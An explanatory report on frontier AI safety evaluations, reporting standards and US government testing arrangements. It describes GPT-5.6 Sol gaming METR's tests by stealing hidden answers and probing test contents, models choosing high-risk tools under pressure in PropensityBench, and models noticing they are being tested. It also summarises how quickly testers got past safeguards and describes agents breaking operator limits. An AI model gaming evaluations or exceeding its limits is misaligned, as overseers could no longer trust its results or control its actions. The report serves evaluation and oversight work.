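# Sharing AI safety evaluation results, and the evidence that would justify a pause or a release

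## Who tests advanced AI models and what is decided from the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers, government institutes and a small number of independent organisations run these tests on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. The results can affect whether a developer releases a model to everyone, limits who can use it, delays release, or stops training.

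Advanced AI models need testing because developers do not choose their abilities one by one. A model acquires its abilities in training, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that some harmful abilities emerge without anyone having sought or foreseen them.

### What the tests measure

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format taken from hacking competitions. Evaluators hide a short string of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and the model has to find the weakness, exploit it and retrieve the flag. Harder tests require many steps in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, built a mock company network called The Last Ones, on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a person would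 need about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. UK AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished in six of ten attempts.

The mock network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It did not determine whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

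A score also depends on the evaluators' effort. They supply the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions) and set a computing budget. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it can raise scores considerably. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), two weeks of work on the harness raised one leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

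In biology, evaluators cannot test the harmful act, so they test parts of it and stand-ins for it. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available means.

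A person who has a written protocol may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 novices did laboratory tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people given AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and the models are now more than a year old, so the trial offers little reassurance about current ones. When a report refers to "biological uplift", readers should still check whether the participants did written tasks or laboratory work.

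A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unasked, whereas the evaluations described above test what it can do when asked. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated dangerous tools, put them under pressure, such as scarce resources or a chance of more autonomy, and recorded which tools they chose. The models frequently chose the high-risk ones, although they lacked the ability to carry out such acts unaided. A model can therefore have a dangerous tendency without the ability to act on it, and the reverse is also possible. As a cautious rule for combining the two kinds of result, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Under this rule, good propensity results add to the assurance a developer needs before deployment but do not cancel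 the capability finding.

Safeguards such as trained refusals, filters and account checks keep users from a model's dangerous abilities, and they need their own tests. Experts pose as attackers and time how long they take to get through. UK AISI needed about ten minutes with one model and over seven hours with another released six months later. By December 2025 it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Capability testers often want safeguards removed, and developers frequently give the US government models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A capability score may therefore describe a version of a model that ordinary users will never use.

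### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models, with deeper access and more knowledge of the design than any outsider has. Twelve of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had published safety policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will act.

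METR is an independent evaluator, a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete without help. Apollo Research, based in London, focuses on deception, including whether models pursue aims they hide from their developers. Such organisations depend on developers for access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their work less rigorous.

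UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. It works with developers to find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards, but has no legal power to stop a release. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is a centre within NIST that was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At the time, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally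 to a White House office.

Since June 2026, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, has been responsible for deciding which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber ability and therefore count as covered frontier models. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created this role. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers under the EU's AI Act, whereas the British and American institutes have no law to enforce.

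The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as it is now called, has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the EU, Britain and the United States. Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (December 2025). The network shares knowledge about methods and does not make decisions about particular models.

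Government testing of advanced AI models began with voluntary pledges. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models before release, and the British and American institutes were founded that year. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies. Later in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute. Britain's institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security" in February 2025, the Trump administration dropped the word from the American institute's name in June, and the international network dropped it in December, as Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. In Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, James judged that the core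 work of the American centre, CAISI, had stayed largely the same. A larger change came in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, whose cyber abilities alarmed governments and banks. Within a month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs. The agreements support testing in classified settings. The executive order that gave the NSA its role followed in June.

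### What can follow from a result

A test result can feed six decisions, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

1. Full release: anyone may use the model, without special protections against misuse. The developer decides.
2. Release with safeguards: the public gets the model, behind refusals, filters and account checks. The developer decides, in many cases after outside testers have attacked the protections.
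3. Restricted release: only vetted users get the model, or some of its functions. Anthropic chose this for Mythos Preview, which it limited to approved organisations, as Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. The developer decides, though in the United States it may choose to pick the first users together with the government.
4. Delay: the developer puts off the release until it has more evidence or better protections. An outside evaluator or institute can ask for more time but cannot impose it.
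5. Withdrawal after release: the developer cuts off access to a model that people already use. This works only while the developer controls access, because nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. In the EU, the Commission can also demand a withdrawal under the AI Act.
6. Pause of training: the developer stops a training run until stated conditions are met. Shevlane and colleagues argued that sufficiently worrying results should be enough to pause a run or to delay one that has yet to start.

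The ranking is rough, since a two-week pause in training may cost a company less than withdrawing a product that customers have built on. "Pause" is also ambiguous, because developers use it for stopping internal use or deployment as well as training.

The developer appears in every entry on the list, and in most entries only the developer has the power to decide. Executive Order 14409 creates no licensing requirement, so a US official who wanted to force a developer's decision would need some other legal authority. Developers are bound mainly by their own commitments. METR found that nine of twelve policies gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Developers can rewrite these policies, and some have done so after a model crossed an existing risk threshold, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*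 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

### From the test bench to the decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in six weeks and gives an outside evaluator access to it with the safeguards off. In the second week, the model completes a takeover of a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. None of the developer's earlier models had ever completed the takeover.

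Evaluators have to establish what they found before anyone argues about what to do. They read the logs, because a model may reach the goal through a fault in the test environment that no real network would have. They also record the exact version of the model, the harness and the computing budget, since each can change the score (the two versions of Mythos Preview scored three and six out of ten on the same network). The results then support only the narrow claim that this version, with these tools and this budget, can take over a small network that nobody is defending.

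The developer learns of the finding immediately, but whether the evaluator may tell anyone else depends on the terms of its access. The developer can take the finding to UK AISI or CAISI, and rivals with similarly capable models would have good reason to want it too. The public also has an interest, but a full account of the break-in would help attackers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute has argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding hazardous details.

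Two people inside the company interpret the finding in opposite ways. One says that the score exaggerates the danger because real networks have defenders. The other says that the score understates it because the model was still making progress when the budget ran out. Both have a point, and UK AISI attached both cautions to its own results for Mythos Preview. A success shows that the model has the ability, at least under test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough, or that the model could tell it was being tested and behaved differently. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. If the model had failed all ten attempts, that would therefore have been weaker evidence of safety than the developer might assume.

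Even if a second team repeats the test and gets much the same result, that may not be enough to change the release plan. It depends on the threshold the developer has set, what attackers can already do with models on the market, and how hard the safeguards are to bypass. If experts can bypass them in ten minutes, the safeguards offer little protection, and the realistic choices are a restricted release or a delay. If experts need several days, the developer might release the model and monitor its users closely.

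The French evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to settle beforehand which decision their work will inform and what results would change the next step. A developer that skips this will be choosing its standard of proof after seeing the results and with a launch date already set. Relatedly, Shevlane and colleagues advised developers in 2023 not to make firm promises to customers or investors about when a model will be released.

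## What an evaluation report must contain

The people who decide on a release, a restriction or a pause rarely run the tests themselves. They work from a report, and the score in it can depend heavily on choices the evaluators made. Much of the list below comes from two publications. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on running tests. The other is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI safety institute wrote.

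### The claim, the model and its safeguards

A report should open by naming a threat and making a claim about it that is specific enough to be wrong. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named two threats: that the model might automate AI research, and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. METR claimed that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to both. A reader worried about biological weapons can see immediately that the report doesn't cover them. When evaluators leave the claim out, readers supply their own, and may treat a score on hacking puzzles as a prediction about attacks on power stations.

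Evaluators must also identify the exact version of the model they tested and the company that hosted it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model so much in the weeks before release that the evaluated version no longer matches the one on sale. According to the International Network's guidance, the same model may also have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it, for example because one company has compressed it to save computing power. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the finding applies to the model that customers will use, and a second team cannot repeat the test.

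A model with its safeguards on may score low either because it could not do the task or because it refused to. Evaluators therefore need to state whether the safeguards were on and describe any attempts to get around them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual refusals and filters.

### Harness, elicitation and computing budget

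In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories instead of losing them. That run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

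OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the general point.

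ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, whereas the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous capability, the Provider Adapter score usually matters more, since an attacker will use whatever works best. When a report doesn't name the harness, readers may compare scores from different harnesses without realizing it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

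The report should have a separate entry on elicitation that states what the evaluators tried, what they discarded, how long they spent and which tasks they used for tuning. If they refine their prompts on the same tasks that they report, the score will overstate the model's ability, and the network's guidance lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest unseen for the final run. If a report leaves out elicitation, a model's failure is hard to interpret because readers can't tell whether the evaluators spent an afternoon or a month on the model.

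An evaluation report must state the computing budget, including the money spent, the reasoning setting and the limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with reasoning on "low" and 62.7% on "max". Without the budget, a reader cannot tell whether an attempt failed because the model lacked the ability or because the evaluators set the limit too low, or how much a successful attack would cost a criminal.

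### Runs, scoring and the human baseline

The report must state how many attempts the model made at each task and how the evaluators combined the results. Suppose a model breaks into a system once in ten attempts. Its average success rate is 10%, but it scores 100% under "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. The 100% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the 10% figure to one who will set off an alarm by failing. Without these details, a reader could mistake one figure for the other.

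METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculated the horizon from its successes and failures.

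The trouble was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face. METR calculated the result in three ways:

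| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not regard any of the three values as robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours" next to that conclusion would greatly overestimate how much the measurement supported it.

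How to score attempts in which the model cheats depends on the threat. A stolen answer is useless to a company that wants software written, so METR's usual rule of counting these attempts as failures makes sense there. But finding and exploiting an unintended flaw is close to the skill needed for a network intrusion, so counting every such attempt as a failure could understate the danger. Counting them all as successes could overstate it, because real tasks seldom come with an answer to steal.

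A report that compares a model with people must also state who the people were, what tools they had, and whether the evaluators counted those who failed. Without these details, readers cannot tell which humans a "human-level" model was compared with. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the players who completed it, so people who gave up do not affect the baseline. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the benchmark's own measure. Both can be true, since people may solve a game inefficiently and not everyone solves it.

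### Uncertainty and what was not tested

Every score needs a confidence interval. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Without the interval, a decision-maker may treat that difference as progress, or as a reason to restrict one model and release the other.

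Evaluators should also list what they did not test, because readers tend to assume that anything left out was not a problem. METR, for example, wrote that it had focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than on whether the model's aims were safe, because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk for now. This part of the report should also include any signs that the model recognised it was being tested and any faults in the test environment.

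Readers also need to know the evaluator's ties to the developer. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

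### How much the evaluator could see

An evaluator's depth of access limits the claims the evaluator can make. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code asks developers that signed it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can support |
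|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and answers only ("black-box"), including versions without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to turn filters off; basic facts about training data and the developer's own results; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance, and reports of obvious weaknesses. Suits minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training of the model on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each answer, the responses of the safety filters, and a detailed account of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of the most the model can do, and targeted tests of safeguards. Suits large jumps in ability |
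| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal workings ("white-box"), full access to the filters, a breakdown of the training data, and the developer's complete test reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | The most accurate risk assessments, and checks on the developer's own claims. Suits cases where the release depends on the result |

The extra training at AL2 can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, so a failure to find a harmful ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than the same result at AL1. Deeper access also gives the evaluator more information that could leak, including design secrets and ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that contracts and technical controls can contain this risk, and that developers could offer AL2 now.

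As of January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. The access to GPT-5.6 Sol that METR lists in its report can be classed as black-box. External evaluators had only one week each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Three joint exercises

Government institutes learned how much these details matter by running tests together. The international network has held three joint exercises, which were mainly about methods and were not meant to decide whether a model was safe.

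In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

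On a reading test, Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7, and no correction could remove the gap. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions, so they measured something closer to its best performance. Britain and the United States reported margins of error of less than half a point, although their scores were more than nine points apart. A margin of error covers only chance variation within one team's method, not the difference that another team's method would make.

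The network presented its second exercise, on languages, in Paris in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), also lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers for safety, and its scores looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers then found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The institutes also ran hacking tasks on Mistral Large, with translations from Japan and South Korea. This time they had agreed on prompts and software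 beforehand, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results.

By July 2025 the network had moved on to evaluating agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The same nine members took part, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), and the published list does not include the United States. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that checking only an agent's final answer can miss risks in how it got there.

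UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers about the safety of an agent's behaviour in 23% and 28% of cases. These results come from the half of the exercise led by Singapore, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. In most languages, the AI graders were more lenient than the human reviewers. A report that relies on an automated grader without comparing it with human judgement could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

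Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. More randomness in the output (a higher "temperature") lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and small changes to prompts and tools made little difference. The test machines had faults in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. Both models were weaker than today's, and UK AISI cautioned that a tight token limit could hide the abilities of stronger ones.

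### What the network agreed

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. The network agreed that evaluators should set their objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and decide whether to measure the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Even with little money, they should check for serious faults, for example by reading transcripts. They should report each evaluation separately, with headline findings that a non-specialist can understand. They should also estimate uncertainty, make test conditions realistic, and consider how results vary across languages and cultures.

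NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary, and members left five questions open:

- whether evaluators should always work from a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to harm
- what to do first when time and money are short
- how much to publish
- how flexible report templates should be
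- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, rather than the model alone

The network's guidance for outside evaluators, completed in July, covers only automatically graded tests. It leaves out agents, safeguards, propensity, human uplift and the interpretation of results. It therefore excludes most of the evidence that could justify a restriction or a pause, although many of its recommendations also apply to agent tests. UK AISI has said that agents will get particular attention in the next round. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft American guide that does have a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026.

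The Canadian institute recommends preparing different versions of the report for different readers. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under controls. The public version should leave out hazardous details and a large share of the test questions, because developers may otherwise train future models on those questions, deliberately or not.

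### A specimen report

The report below is invented, including the model, the evaluator and every figure. It adds detail to the previous section's hypothetical case of a model that takes over a simulated company network.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With safeguards off, the model took full control of a small, undefended company network in 2 of 10 attempts. The developer's earlier models never did so. |
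| Threat | Criminals use the model to break into small firms that have no security staff. |
| Decision | Whether to release the model to the public in four weeks. |
| Model version | Release candidate 3, on the developer's own servers. The developer plans further training before release. |
| Safeguards | Version without refusal training; all filters off. |
| Harness and elicitation | The evaluator's own harness, with a command line and common hacking tools. Two staff spent four days on prompts, using three practice networks that do not appear in the results. |
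| Computing budget | 50 million tokens per attempt at the highest reasoning setting, or about $900. In five failed attempts the model was still making progress when the budget ran out. |
| Runs | Ten attempts. The report includes all of them. |
| Scoring rule | Success means administrator control of every machine. Two people read all ten logs. In one attempt the model used a password that staff had left in the test files by mistake. This counts as a failure; counting it as a success would give 3 of 10. |
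| Human baseline | Two professional security testers, with the same tools, took 11 and 16 hours. Both succeeded. |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the success rate: about 6% to 51%. |
| Not tested | Networks with defenders or alarms; larger networks; the safeguards planned for release; whether the model would attack unasked. In four attempts the model's reasoning mentioned that this might be a test. |
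| Access and interests | AL1. The developer paid for the computing and checked the text for trade secrets. It had no right to change the conclusions. |
| Withheld from the public version | The weaknesses that the model exploited, the prompts and the full logs. The developer has all three. |

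## Reporting results to governments

A developer with a report like the specimen above has no single government office to send it to. Reporting to the US federal government is voluntary. The EU has a reporting law backed by fines, California has had one since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Depending on the route, officials receive a document about the model or the model itself, which they then test.

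### The CAISI agreements

By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these agreements, developers hand over models, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and government staff produce the evaluation results. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations.

The first agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, promised the government access to "major new models" both before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests, and they left out several frontier developers.

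Officials used to depend heavily on what companies told them. A former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* said that intelligence agencies' earlier access had involved "a lot of hand holding" from developers, who explained what they expected the model to do. Now that officials run their own tests, they can find abilities that the developer missed. They can then warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

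In October 2026 the centre, by then called CAISSI, asked developers for a second kind of information. With the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), it published ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents" during training and testing. In a control incident, an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaks the limits its operator had set. The agencies ask developers to report these incidents, and near-misses, to CAISSI and to a security centre within the NSA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an outside attacker tricked the agent into it. Officials would learn from these reports what models do without being told to, which a capability test alone would not reveal. But reporting is voluntary, so a developer can keep an embarrassing near-miss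 to itself.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The White House first drafted a longer review. A version that circulated in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its public release, also on a voluntary basis. President Trump called off the signing at the last minute, saying that he disliked parts of the order and feared it would hurt American companies in their competition with China. He signed a shorter version on 2 June. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

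1. **A classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting the White House and NIST, develop secret tests of a model's cyber abilities. They also determine the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".
2. **Designation.** The developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, defence officials.
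3. **Access.** The developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government's side of the bargain includes rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who gets early access. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, for example, find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar model.
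5. **No licensing.** Nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Under the order, the 30 days in the third step run before release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public release. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* incorrectly described them as running before release to the public. If a developer wanted to give a group of banks access on 1 March 2027, the government could have the model from 30 January, and the public might get it in May or not at all. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still be within the framework.

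The process covers only cyber abilities. A developer that found its model could help with biological weapons would have no reason to use the process, though CAISI's agreements could still cover the finding. The order also doesn't require developers to submit their own test results. In the specimen case, the developer could ask the NSA whether a model that takes over a small network in two of ten attempts crosses the threshold, but it could also release the model without asking. The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

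Critics doubt that the process is voluntary in practice, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. They have some grounds, because the government can pressure developers in other ways, and developers who have seen it do so may treat an official's request as an instruction. About ten days after the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. According to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to limit its most advanced models to partners chosen by the government.

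### The dispute over secrecy

The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete but has not published it. The public therefore knows the framework's outline from the order, but little about how officials apply it.

By then CAISI had already stopped publishing its model assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop while agencies implemented the new order. Officials also had it take down the May announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Testing continued internally. The account relied on unnamed sources, but the November report by the Associated Press is consistent with it and adds that Congress began asking about the halt in August. The centre did still publish the October guidance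 on control incidents.

The White House showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most smaller and open-source developers were not included, and more than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to ask for the framework's publication. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

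The government first responded within two weeks by releasing 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

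Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and the accompanying index. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but Protect Democracy has posted both documents, so readers can check the summary. The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore approving partners five weeks before the framework was finished, and the NSA had presumably designated at least one model. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

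The government defends secrecy mainly on national security grounds. In its letter, it claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage", and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that developers supplied for security purposes. There are good practical reasons to keep parts of the process secret. Leaked cyber tests would lose their value once the tasks reached models' training data. A description of the threshold could show foreign intelligence services which abilities American officials can detect. A list of trusted partners would show attackers where they could steal access to a model that is good at hacking. Developers may also share less if they expect their information to become public.

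One argument against secrecy is that it enables abuse of power. Allen argues that the executive is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. He points out that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, adds that secrecy leads to mistakes that openness would have prevented. Secrecy is also unfair to small developers, who cannot prepare for a review whose rules only their larger rivals have read. After an accident, outsiders could not tell whether the model had skipped the review, passed an outdated test, or failed and been released anyway.

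The government's position has also shifted. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy in September by saying the government would not share material with everyone merely because it was unclassified. TecnoAndroid also described the framework as unclassified and the benchmark as classified. Yet the October letter cites Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which applies only to properly classified material, as one ground for withholding the framework. Either officials classified the document at some point or the earlier accounts were wrong.

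Security is a strong reason to keep secret the test tasks, details of how a model broke into a system, and probably the partners' names. It is a much weaker reason to keep the procedure secret. Officials could publish how long a review takes, who sees the results and what makes a company eligible as a trusted partner without revealing any tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish such eligibility criteria, and criticises the NSA's role in both setting the standard and judging models against it. For now, people outside the process can't infer from the government's silence about a released model that the model passed.

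### Model Reports in the European Union

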